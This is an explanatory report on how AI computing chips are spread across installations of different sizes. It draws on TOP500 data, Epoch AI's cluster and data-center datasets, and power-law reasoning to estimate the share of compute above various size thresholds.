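# How AI Chips Are Spread Across Sites of Different Sizes

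## Counting AI chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built to do the many low-precision multiplications and additions that AI requires in parallel. The best-known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. Owners keep these chips in installations of very different sizes. A university department may have a single server with eight chips, a national computing center may have a few thousand, and the largest campuses have hundreds of thousands. What share of the world's AI computing capacity is in installations of more than 100,000 chips, more than 10,000, and more than 1,000? The answer helps in estimating how much computing a law would cover if it applied only to installations above a certain size.

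Nobody publishes a register of installations that would show how AI chips are spread across sites of different sizes. The European Union comes closest. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. The reports cover energy, water, waste heat and floor area, among other things, for all computing equipment and not only for AI. Figures for individual data centers are confidential, and the public sees only totals for each member state and for the Union. A draft EU rating scheme, summarized by the law firm Philip Lee, would lift that confidentiality only for the information on a data center's label.

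The United States is further behind. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, launched voluntary pilot studies. The EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the region around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center. On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) gives the number of filers as 1,400 and the deadline for comments as January 26, 2027. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would have the agency publish what it collects about existing and planned data centers. The disclosures Edwards lists include ownership, electricity and union labor, but not chips.

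Anyone who wants to know how AI chips are distributed across sites has to piece it together from supercomputer rankings, satellite images, company announcements and sales figures. These sources disagree partly because they do not all count the same units.

### From one chip to a campus

An H100, the NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts according to NVIDIA. Chips are usually installed in servers of eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. NVIDIA lists the power consumption of its server of eight B300s, a more recent chip, as 14.5 kW, or about 1.8 kW per chip including the other components.

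In NVIDIA's reference design, four of these eight-chip servers fill a rack and draw about 56 kW. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200 describes a much denser rack, which holds 72 GPUs in eighteen trays of four, connects them with fast copper links, and draws about 120 kW. Racks with the newer GB300 need somewhat more power. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for its version.

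A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, the basic unit has 72 servers and 576 GPUs. Each GPU has its own cable to a first layer of switches, and a second layer connects those switches so that data can pass between any two servers. Eight units make a cluster of 4,608 GPUs. Eighteen units make a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, which needs 216 switches and over 20,000 cables. Each server draws 14.5 kW, so the servers draw about 1 MW in a one-unit cluster and about 19 MW in an eighteen-unit cluster.

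Figures for buildings and campuses are mostly estimates. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is a useful example because its eight buildings are alike. According to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, one building has about 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW of IT power, and the whole campus has 824 MW. IT power is the electrical capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a whole facility's peak demand by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest data-center operators, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence for the particular site.

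These numbers are fairly consistent. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings a B300 in an eight-chip server to just under 2.1 kW. The Abilene building also uses just under 2.1 kW per chip. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 recent NVIDIA chips need about 2 MW of IT power, 10,000 need 20 MW and 100,000 need 200 MW. Older chips need less, around 1.3 kW each for the H100. At 2 kW per chip, the European threshold of 500 kW corresponds to roughly 250 recent chips, and the proposed American one to 500 at most. Both are low enough to cover every installation with more than 1,000 such chips. The obstacles to a usable register are the limits on what operators must report and what governments publish.

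### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that their number says little about computing capacity. The usual remedy is to convert everything to H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip) / (1.979 × 10^15)

A chip's H100 equivalents (H100e) are its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100, which is 1,979 teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second). NVIDIA's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3,958 teraFLOPS. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Most work does not meet that condition, so Epoch AI halves the listed speeds of the H100 and other chips. For example, NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second) for a rack of 72 B300s, or 10 petaFLOPS per chip. Epoch AI halves that to 5 petaFLOPS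 and divides by the H100's 1.979, so each B300 in such a rack counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Two sites in Epoch AI's data show how far chip counts can mislead. Globaia (2026) reproduces the data as they stood on September 4, 2026, with the chips at each site:

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Dalton (Georgia, US) | 12,750 B300 | 32,239 | 28 MW |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (Hebei, China) | 213,211 H20 | 31,885 | 169 MW |

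The H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e. Zhangbei has almost seventeen times as many chips as Dalton and six times the power, but nearly the same computing capacity. Zhangbei is far above a threshold of 100,000 chips and Dalton is far below it, but both are far below a threshold of 100,000 H100e. The Abilene building is below the first threshold and above the second, since its 50,000 chips amount to 127,000 H100e.

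Both chip counts are estimates. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) present the chip type as the group's own estimate. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, assumes the chip that the owner was probably installing at the time, and divides the power by what one such chip needs. The last digits of 213,211 are an artifact of that division. A wrong guess about the chip type would change both the number of chips and the H100e.

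H100e is an imperfect measure because it counts peak arithmetic but not memory, which matters a good deal for running large models. A B300 has 288 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, so a B300 would count as 3.6 H100s by memory instead of 2.5. The result also depends on the number format. Epoch AI chose 8-bit floating-point numbers because most of the largest training runs use them, but notes that a 4-bit format is more likely for running a finished model for users. The H100e figure also varies with the server. NVIDIA lists 72 petaFLOPS for its server of eight B300s, or 9 per chip, which gives 2.3 H100e when halved in the same way. These errors are tolerable when adding up world capacity, and are much smaller than the factor of seventeen between Dalton and Zhangbei.

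Product names can also cause miscounts. A "GB200" is a module with two B200 GPUs, and a "GB200 NVL72" is a rack with 36 modules and 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean 50,000 GPUs when they mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", not 50,000 racks, which would hold 3.6 million GPUs. Epoch AI also mentions 50,000 GB200s in its description of the first Abilene building, which a reader could take for 100,000 GPUs. But the 127,000 H100e for that building fit only a count of 50,000 GPUs, at about 2.5 H100e each.

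Chip counts still need converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) even when a site's power is known, because chips also differ in computing per watt. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Abilene, at 1,037 MW against 824 MW, but Epoch AI puts its computing capacity lower, at 818,000 H100e against 1,019,000.

### One place, several counts

Once the chips are converted, counting installations still requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. "Installation" is the broadest term and covers any group of AI chips in one place, from a single server upward. A site is one or more nearby buildings with a common hardware owner or operator. Epoch AI uses this definition for its list of large data centers, with a rule of thumb that the buildings are less than 10 km apart. The buildings need not share a network. A campus is a site with several buildings, and it may contain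 one or more clusters.

Abilene can therefore be listed as one site of 1,019,000 H100e or as eight buildings of about 127,000 each. The campus and each building exceed 100,000 H100e, but counted in chips, the campus has about 400,000 and no single building reaches 100,000. The campus boundary is also debatable. OpenAI and Oracle gave up six further buildings planned there, and Lockwood reports in *AI datacenters* that Microsoft then partnered with the developer Crusoe to lease them, along with 700 MW of capacity. Microsoft's buildings may belong to the same site as Oracle's if a site is defined by a common developer or operator, but probably not if it is defined by a common owner of the chips.

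Tenants complicate counting at smaller sites in the same way. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s in part of an Atlanta data center. A list by owner would show a cluster of about 12,400 chips, while a list by building would also include any chips the other tenants have. At Dalton, Core Scientific bought the site, CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them, though Epoch AI marks OpenAI's role as speculative. Separate tables of computing for OpenAI, CoreWeave and Core Scientific could each include the same 32,000 H100e, so adding the tables together could count them three times.

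The opposite problem arises when one cluster or project spreads over several places. Meta's Prometheus occupies several separate plots in and around a business park in New Albany, Ohio, with Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Epoch AI lists it as a single data center of 770,000 H100e. In its dataset on GPU clusters, however, Epoch AI requires a cluster to be on one continuous campus, and *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the recommended download leaves out clusters not known to be in a single location. European operators must file a report for each data center, even when several share a campus.

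Compilers of lists also merge and divide entries for convenience. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s as one entry of 49,152. In the GPU-cluster dataset, an upgrade that raises performance by more than 20% or changes most of the chips gets a new record, and the old record links to it. Adding up every record without following the links would count some chips more than once.

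The best unit depends on the purpose. The cluster matters most for what one training run can use, the site for what an inspector or a satellite can find, and the owner's total for who controls the computing. The site is the most natural unit for describing how AI chips are spread across places, but a share "above 100,000" means little unless the reader knows whether the threshold applies to a cluster, a site or an owner's total.

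### The share of installations and the share of compute

A threshold also divides both the number of installations and the computing inside them, and the two shares can be very different. Suppose the world had just ten installations, all with H100s, so that the number of chips equals the number of H100e. Suppose they held 600,000, 250,000, 80,000, 40,000, 20,000, 5,000, 3,000, 1,500, 400 and 100 chips, for a total of one million.

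| Larger than | Installations | Share of installations | Chips in them | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 20% | 850,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50% | 990,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 80% | 999,500 | 99.95% |

Now add 10,000 offices, each with one server of eight chips. The share of installations above 100,000 chips falls from 20% to 0.02%, because only two of the 10,010 installations are that large. The share of compute in installations above 100,000 chips falls only from 85% to 79%, because the new servers hold just 80,000 chips in total. So even if almost all AI installations are small, we learn very little from that about where the computing is. The share of compute is what matters for that question. It is the fraction of the world stock in installations above a given size, where the world stock is all AI computing capacity that makers have sold and owners have not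 yet retired.

The share of compute still depends on the choice of unit. Suppose the largest of the ten installations is a campus of eight buildings with 75,000 chips each. If we count buildings instead of campuses, only the installation of 250,000 chips remains above the 100,000-chip threshold, and the share of compute above that threshold drops from 85% to 25%. The share above 10,000 chips stays at 99%. The highest threshold is the most sensitive to the choice of unit because a campus can exceed it even when none of its buildings do.

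### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large members hold much of the total. People's heights are not like this: the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the combined height of the crowd. Wealth is, and one billionaire in the same stadium may own more than everyone else there. Installations of AI chips plausibly resemble wealth, and a common way to describe such a distribution is a power law:

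N(larger than x) ∝ x^(-a)

Here N is the number of installations larger than x, and the exponent a, called the tail index, measures how fast installations become rarer as size increases. With a = 1, each tenfold increase in x divides N by 10, so installations above 10,000 chips are one tenth as common as those above 1,000. The same increase divides N by only about 3 when a = 0.5, and by about 32 when a = 1.5.

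When a = 1, installations in each tenfold size band are ten times as large as those in the band below but one tenth as many, so every band holds the same amount of computing. When a is below 1, the number of installations falls more slowly than their size grows, so each band holds more computing than the one below it and the largest installations dominate the total. When a is above 1, the many small installations together hold more computing than the few large ones.

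The difference is large even for modest changes in a. Suppose that installations range from 10 chips to 1,000,000 and follow the power law throughout. The shares of compute are then:

| Tail index a | Above 100,000 | Above 10,000 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 3% | 10% |

These are illustrations, not estimates. The actual index has to come from curves fitted to evidence, and a single index may well not hold over five orders of magnitude. But the illustrations show which gaps in the evidence would cause large errors. If a is near 0.5, a survey that missed every installation up to 1,000 chips would miss only 3% of the computing, but one that overlooked a handful of giant campuses could be badly wrong. If a is near 1.5, missing the installations up to 1,000 chips would leave out nine tenths of the computing.

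An index below 1 also means that, without an upper limit on size, the average installation would be infinitely large. The average of a growing sample never settles, because a much larger installation eventually appears and raises it. Money and electricity limit the size of real campuses, but the total number of chips then depends heavily on where the limit lies. With a = 0.5, raising the largest possible size from one million chips to two million increases the share of chips in installations of more than 100,000 from 69% to 78%. With a = 1.5, that share would stay below 1%.

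## The TOP500 list of supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners submit a test result. It has come out twice a year since 1993. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany.

The test is Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. The score is the number of arithmetic operations the machine sustains per second. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Many scientific simulations need that accuracy, but AI mostly works with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

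Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and owners choose an n that suits their machine. For LineShine, the Chinese system at the top of the list, the data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives an n of 37.6 million. That means 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's measured speed. An owner who wants a place on the list therefore has to take the whole machine out of service for a while and then publish how fast it is. National laboratories have good reason to do this because they compete for the top places, but a company that is training models or renting out its chips has much less reason.

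### The November 2026 list

TOP500 (2026) announced the newest list on November 16, 2026. The top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. ServerNews' Russian-language report *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the total performance as 19.57 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS). Of the 500 systems, 291 (58%) have accelerators, and the other 209 contain no AI chips. The system at rank 500 reaches 2.857 petaFLOPS.

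The list gives the number of cores in each system but not the number of chips, so we divide the total cores by the cores per chip. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses AMD's MI300A chip, which has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics units. The list counts each graphics unit as a core, which makes 252 cores per chip, so El Capitan's 11,340,000 cores correspond to 45,000 chips. We calculated the other counts below similarly and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

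| Rank | System | Country | PetaFLOPS | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | none |
| 2 | El Capitan | US | 1,809 | 45,000 AMD MI300A |
| 3 | Frontier | US | 1,353 | 38,400 AMD MI250X |
| 4 | Aurora | US | 1,012 | 63,700 Intel GPU Max |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000 | 23,500 NVIDIA GH200 |
| 6 | HPC7 | Italy | 572 | 13,700 AMD MI300A |
| 7 | Eagle | US | 561 | 14,400 NVIDIA H100 |
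| 8 | HPC6 | Italy | 478 | 13,300 AMD MI250X |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 442 | none |
| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 435 | 10,400 NVIDIA GH200 |

LineShine has 11% of the list's total performance, and the top ten systems together have 50%. In June, the top hundred had between 83% and 88%. This range follows from the figures of Meuer and colleagues, in which the 58 fastest systems had 14.69 of the list's 18.73 exaFLOPS and each of the next 42 had between 22 and 44 petaFLOPS.

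### The slope and the tail index

If sizes follow a power law, a graph of performance against rank is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A system's rank is simply the number of systems at least as fast, so the slope of that line gives the tail index:

performance at rank r ∝ r^(-b), with a = 1/b

Between rank 10 and rank 500, the rank increases 50-fold and performance falls 152-fold. The slope is therefore −log(152)/log(50), or about −1.28, and the tail index is 0.78. A few intermediate ranks show how straight the line is:

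| Ranks | PetaFLOPS | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2,198 to 435 | −0.70 |
| 10 to 50 | 435 to 55.8 | −1.28 |
| 50 to 100 | 55.8 to 22.7 | −1.30 |
| 100 to 500 | 22.7 to 2.86 | −1.29 |

The line fits surprisingly well from rank 10 down, but the top of the list is much flatter. If the line continued up to rank 1, the fastest system would have about 8.4 exaFLOPS, almost four times what LineShine has.

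With an index of 0.78, each tenfold size band would hold about 1.7 times as much performance as the band below it.

### How the shape has changed

The list used to be less unequal. Dror Feitelson's *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data* found two regularities in the lists of the 1990s. A machine's rank number doubled every year as faster machines came in, and so did the speed needed for rank 500. A machine at rank 250 would therefore be at about rank 500 a year later, when that rank required twice the speed. So it had to be about twice as fast as the current machine at rank 500. By the same argument, rank 125 was twice as fast as rank 250, and so on up the list.

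This makes speed inversely proportional to rank, a pattern known as a Zipf distribution, with a slope of −1 and a tail index of 1. Feitelson found this pattern fitted the 1994 and 1995 lists very well. The fit then got worse because machines near the bottom were faster than predicted. The machines at the very top were always slower than predicted, and still are.

By 2003 the slope was only about −0.67, corresponding to a tail index of 1.5, according to Feitelson's *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data*, which fits a line from rank 32 to the end of the list. The bottom of the list had been catching up from 1997 to 2003, with speed doubling every 13.5 months at rank 500 and every 16.6 months at rank 16. The machine at rank 100 was about three times as fast as the last one in 2003, and is now eight times as fast.

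The argument from turnover also works when the two growth rates differ. If the speed at each rank grows by a factor g per year, and a given machine's rank number grows by a factor k, then b = ln(g)/ln(k). Feitelson's estimates for 2003 are equivalent to g = 1.83 and k = 2.365, which give b = 0.70, close to the slope he measured. The latest list has 27 newcomers, so the machine now at rank 500 was probably at about rank 473 in June. The speed required for rank 500 rose by 7.3% over the same period. Together, these changes imply a slope of −1.27 at the very bottom of the list, almost the same as in the table.

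The biggest change is the slower pace. If the speed at rank 500 kept growing by 7.3% per list, it would take about five years to double. Feitelson counted 333 new machines in the year to November 2003, while the latest half-year added 27. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of newcomers to AI data centers taking the new hardware. This is plausible, but the list contains too few of those data centers to confirm it.

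The tail index of the TOP500 list has gone from 1 to 1.5 and then down to 0.78 within about thirty years, so we can't treat it as a constant and apply it to AI chips.

### The list as evidence on AI chips

The list's most serious problem is that most large AI clusters are never submitted to it. Microsoft's Eagle gets about 39 teraFLOPS from each of its H100s. At that rate, each of Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s would reach about 960 petaFLOPS and rank just below JUPITER. SpaceXAI's 11,000 H100s in Atlanta would rank just below Alps. But Meta, SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon and Oracle had none of the 58 fastest systems in June, and the fastest newcomer in November was a South Korean research machine at rank 12. Microsoft had three of the 58, and the largest, Eagle, dates from 2023.

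Governments can also keep their systems off the list. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine has since entered, but according to TOP500 no other big Chinese system did so in November. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as covering machines that "happened to submit" Linpack results. That seems right, so we can't tell from a machine's absence whether it exists.

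The missing clusters distort the top of the distribution most. Aurora has the most accelerators on the list, about 64,000. The Abilene campus has about 400,000, or six times as many, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has even more computing capacity. A single Abilene building, with 50,000 chips, has more than El Capitan. Someone who relied on the TOP500 alone would conclude that no installation has more than 100,000 AI chips.

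The absence of large private clusters from the list may also partly explain its flat top today. But Feitelson saw the same shortfall in the 1990s, long before such clusters existed, so there must be another cause as well.

We estimate that the whole list has roughly half a million accelerators. The top ten systems have about 220,000. The other 490 have a combined 9.7 exaFLOPS, and would have about 280,000 more accelerators if they got 35 teraFLOPS from each, as Frontier does. The total could easily be off by a third or so. Some of the 9.7 exaFLOPS comes from systems without accelerators, which makes the estimate too high, while older and slower GPUs make it too low. Most of the newer chips are of the H100's generation and count as about one H100e each, and older ones count as less, so the whole TOP500 probably has no more than half of Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e.

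Linpack also puts the machines in the wrong order for this purpose. A related test, HPL-MxP, does much of the calculation at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, with about 4,100 B200s, was 21st on Linpack in June but seventh on HPL-MxP:

| System | Linpack (petaFLOPS) | HPL-MxP (petaFLOPS) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1,742 | 16,700 | 9.6 |
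| Frontier | 1,353 | 11,400 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 7,923 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3,300 | 24.4 |

TOP500 published these results with the June list, but El Capitan's Linpack figure is from an earlier run. Frontier's lead over CHIE-4 shrinks from a factor of 10 on Linpack to 3.5 on HPL-MxP, and LineShine's shrinks from 16 to 2.4. The slope of −1.28 therefore describes how unequal these machines are at 64-bit arithmetic, and how unequal they are in H100e could be quite different.

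The cutoff at rank 500 is low enough to include clusters with well under 1,000 chips. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 445th in June with only 64 GH200 chips. About 60 such chips would be enough to get onto the November list, and 1,000 would rank around 57th. However, small clusters appear on the list only if their owners ran Linpack, and few did.

The list stops at rank 500, so the performance of smaller systems can only be extrapolated. If the slope stayed at −1.28 indefinitely, all the smaller systems together would have about 5 exaFLOPS, a fifth of the combined total for listed and unlisted systems. With the 2003 slope, the sum would grow without limit as more systems were included, so it would depend on how many small systems exist. The list therefore puts no useful upper bound on the total performance of small installations.

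The TOP500 ranks systems rather than sites, so some sites appear more than once. In June, Lawrence Livermore had two systems in the top 14, El Capitan and the smaller Tuolumne, and the Italian oil company Eni had two in the top ten. Combining each site's entries would make the distribution by site somewhat more unequal, but no site on the list would come close to 100,000 chips.

The list is much better evidence for public research machines. In June, research centers and universities owned 29 of the 58 fastest systems, accounting for almost three quarters of the 58 systems' combined performance. Outside China, the list probably omits few public machines with between 1,000 and 64,000 accelerators, because their owners want the prestige and usually announce such purchases anyway. The list covers companies less consistently. Eni, ExxonMobil and Petrobras have entered machines for their own use.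 Smaller cloud companies such as Nebius, Core42 and Northern Data have also entered machines, and a good rank may be useful advertising for them. These entries show that clusters of a few thousand chips exist in many countries, including India, Vietnam and South Africa, but not how many unlisted clusters there are.

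## Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, 2019 to 2025

Many companies that never run Linpack still announce their clusters in press releases, earnings calls and papers about new models, and Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters draws on such reports. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe how they compiled the dataset and what it shows up to March 2025.

The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the resulting 2,500 or so possible systems by hand. They also added machines from the TOP500 and from reports of large training runs. The full dataset has 825 entries. They analyzed the 470 that remained after removing planned systems, probable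 duplicates, doubtful reports and systems that may not be in one place.

A system qualified for the dataset if its chips were suited to AI, it was on one continuous campus, and its peak performance was at least 1% of that of the largest known system when it started operating. The largest known system in March 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, so a new system needed the equivalent of at least 2,000 H100s. Before August 2024, the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 H100s was enough.

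### Coverage

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the computing in all systems that meet their definition. One of their checks compares the number of chips of each type in the dataset with public estimates of how many the makers had produced by the end of 2024:

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
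| NVIDIA A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPU | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 3% |
| NVIDIA H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| All types | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The last column is the number of chips in the dataset divided by estimated production. For the H100 and H200, the paper gives a slightly higher range of 20–37%. The production figures are rough. The TPU figure, for example, is the sum of about two million reported for 2023 and the same number assumed for 2024.

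Coverage varies even more by company. The dataset has 43% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024 and between 14% and 25% of Microsoft's. It has less than 5% of the H100s that Google acquired in 2024, 3% of the similar chips at the Chinese company ByteDance, and none of Apple's. Across the eight companies that Pilz and colleagues checked, coverage is about 15%. They also found a plausible system in the dataset for about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

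Comparing the dataset with all chips produced makes sense only if nearly all of those chips are in systems large enough to be included. Pilz and colleagues expect that the "vast majority" are. They may well be right, but the dataset can't confirm this because it excludes smaller systems.

### The leader and the rest

Five systems led in turn over the dataset's six years, if we count only those at the top in June of each year and in March 2025:

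| Date | Leading system | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US) | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 38,000 | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a (US) | 25,000 | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus (US) | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The H100e figures in this table compare 16-bit speeds instead of 8-bit ones. OceanLight is a doubtful case because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary processors, and Pilz and colleagues hesitated to count them as AI chips. Apart from OceanLight, no leader in the table had more than 40,000 chips until Colossus. Meta's cluster of June 2024 had slightly fewer chips than Summit had five years earlier, but seven times the computing capacity.

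Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend line to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed about equally, both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year.

The systems in the dataset had a combined capacity of 1.0 to 1.13 million H100e in March 2025. The lower figure is the sum of the totals for the United States, China and the European Union, and the higher one comes from assuming that the American total of 850,000 is 75% of the whole. Colossus had 18–20% of the combined capacity. According to Epoch AI's table of clusters, the next largest were a Meta cluster and a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with 100,000 each, and an Oracle cluster with 65,536. Together with Colossus, these three had 41–46%.

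About 400 other systems made up the rest, averaging roughly 1,500 H100e each. The median of a group can't exceed twice its average, because at least half of the members are at least as large as the median. The median system therefore had at most about 3,300 H100e, and Colossus was at least 60 times as large. The gap is probably much wider, since a few large systems pull the average up. Part of the gap reflects age, as the dataset still includes machines from before 2019.

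The share of compute above 100,000 H100e is uncertain even within the dataset. It is 18–20% if only Colossus counts, and 35–40% if the two systems listed at exactly 100,000 also count. Both 100,000 figures are round estimates, and Epoch AI describes the evidence on Goodyear as mostly inference and rumor.

Ownership changed more clearly. Companies' share of the dataset's computing capacity rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The leading private systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by 1.9. As a result, most of the largest systems now belong to companies, which publish less about them than public owners do. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of the performance of the privately owned Colossus.

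### What the entry rule removes

A rule tied to the leader cuts off the lower end of the distribution. To see how much this matters, suppose again that installations range from 10 chips to 1,000,000 and follow a power law. A 1% rule then admits only installations above 10,000 chips:

| Tail index a | Share of compute admitted | True share above 100,000 | Apparent share above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
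| 0.5 | 90% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.7% | 24% |

The apparent share is based on the admitted installations alone. The error is small with an index of 0.5, but with an index of 1.5 the largest installations appear to have a quarter of all computing when they have less than 1%. The large share held by the dataset's top four systems is therefore weak evidence that computing is concentrated worldwide.

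The cutoff also rose, from about 35 H100e in June 2019, when Summit was the leading cluster, to 2,000 in March 2025. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could enter the dataset in July 2024 but not in March 2025. Older entries stay in the dataset while new clusters of the same size are left out, so small clusters seem to disappear over time even if owners are building more of them than ever.

For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's documentation instead sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s. This stops the cutoff from rising, though it still excludes all smaller systems. If the cutoff had kept rising with the largest system, it would now be about 11,000 H100e, and a new cluster of 10,000 H100s would be too small to include.

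### Is the dataset representative?

The researchers can only find systems that someone has reported, so which qualifying systems appear in the dataset depends largely on what owners disclose. Governments usually announce their machines. Cloud companies may advertise their largest clusters but have little reason to describe smaller ones. Chinese owners may withhold information to avoid American sanctions. The searches were also more likely to find NVIDIA chips, since three of the search phrases named the V100, A100 and H100.

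Epoch AI nevertheless believes that the overall distribution is "broadly representative". Its later *Who owns the world's compute?* allows a partial test. It puts Google's share of all computing power sold since 2022 at around 25%, about three quarters of it in TPUs. In the dataset, Google's chips make up only 2.3% of the performance, and the 8,000 H100s listed for Google add less than 1%. The dataset therefore understates Google's share by a factor of about eight.

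The dataset seems to overstate China's share of AI computing. China has 15% of the dataset's performance, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first covers systems located in China in March 2025 and the second covers chips owned by Chinese companies nine months later.

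The dataset probably also overstates the public share. If it included every public system but only 10–20% of all computing, the true public share in 2025 would be 1.5–3%, rather than the 15% in the dataset. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the shift to private owners.

The claim that the dataset is representative fails a simple check on system sizes. If it were a representative sample of 10–20% of systems, it should have missed four to nine other systems like Colossus. Epoch AI's newer data on large sites, collected with a focus on the very largest, show no others in March 2025. Colossus had almost a fifth of the computing power in the dataset, but only about 2–4% of the world's.

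The dataset also leaves out the computing capacity of some very large sites. It lists Google's sites in Papillion, Omaha, New Albany and Columbus as planned, but Epoch AI now estimates that they had about 260,000 H100e in total by March 2025. Papillion alone had 80,000 in August 2024, more than three times as much as the Meta cluster that was the largest in the older dataset in June. For Goodyear in January 2025, the newer estimate is lower than the older one, at 58,000 rather than 100,000.

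These errors do not change the broad findings that companies own most AI computing and that the United States has far more of it than any other country. But the dataset is unreliable for estimating the share of compute in systems of a given size. Pilz and colleagues avoid comparing individual companies or chip types because coverage is uneven.

Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and refers users to its database of AI data centers. The notice gives no reason, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that the old dataset relied mainly on disclosures and media reports, whereas the new one uses satellite images and permits to check capacity and construction independently.

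### The record since August 2024

The newer data make it possible to follow the largest site almost to the present. Epoch AI lists these record holders:

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
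| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

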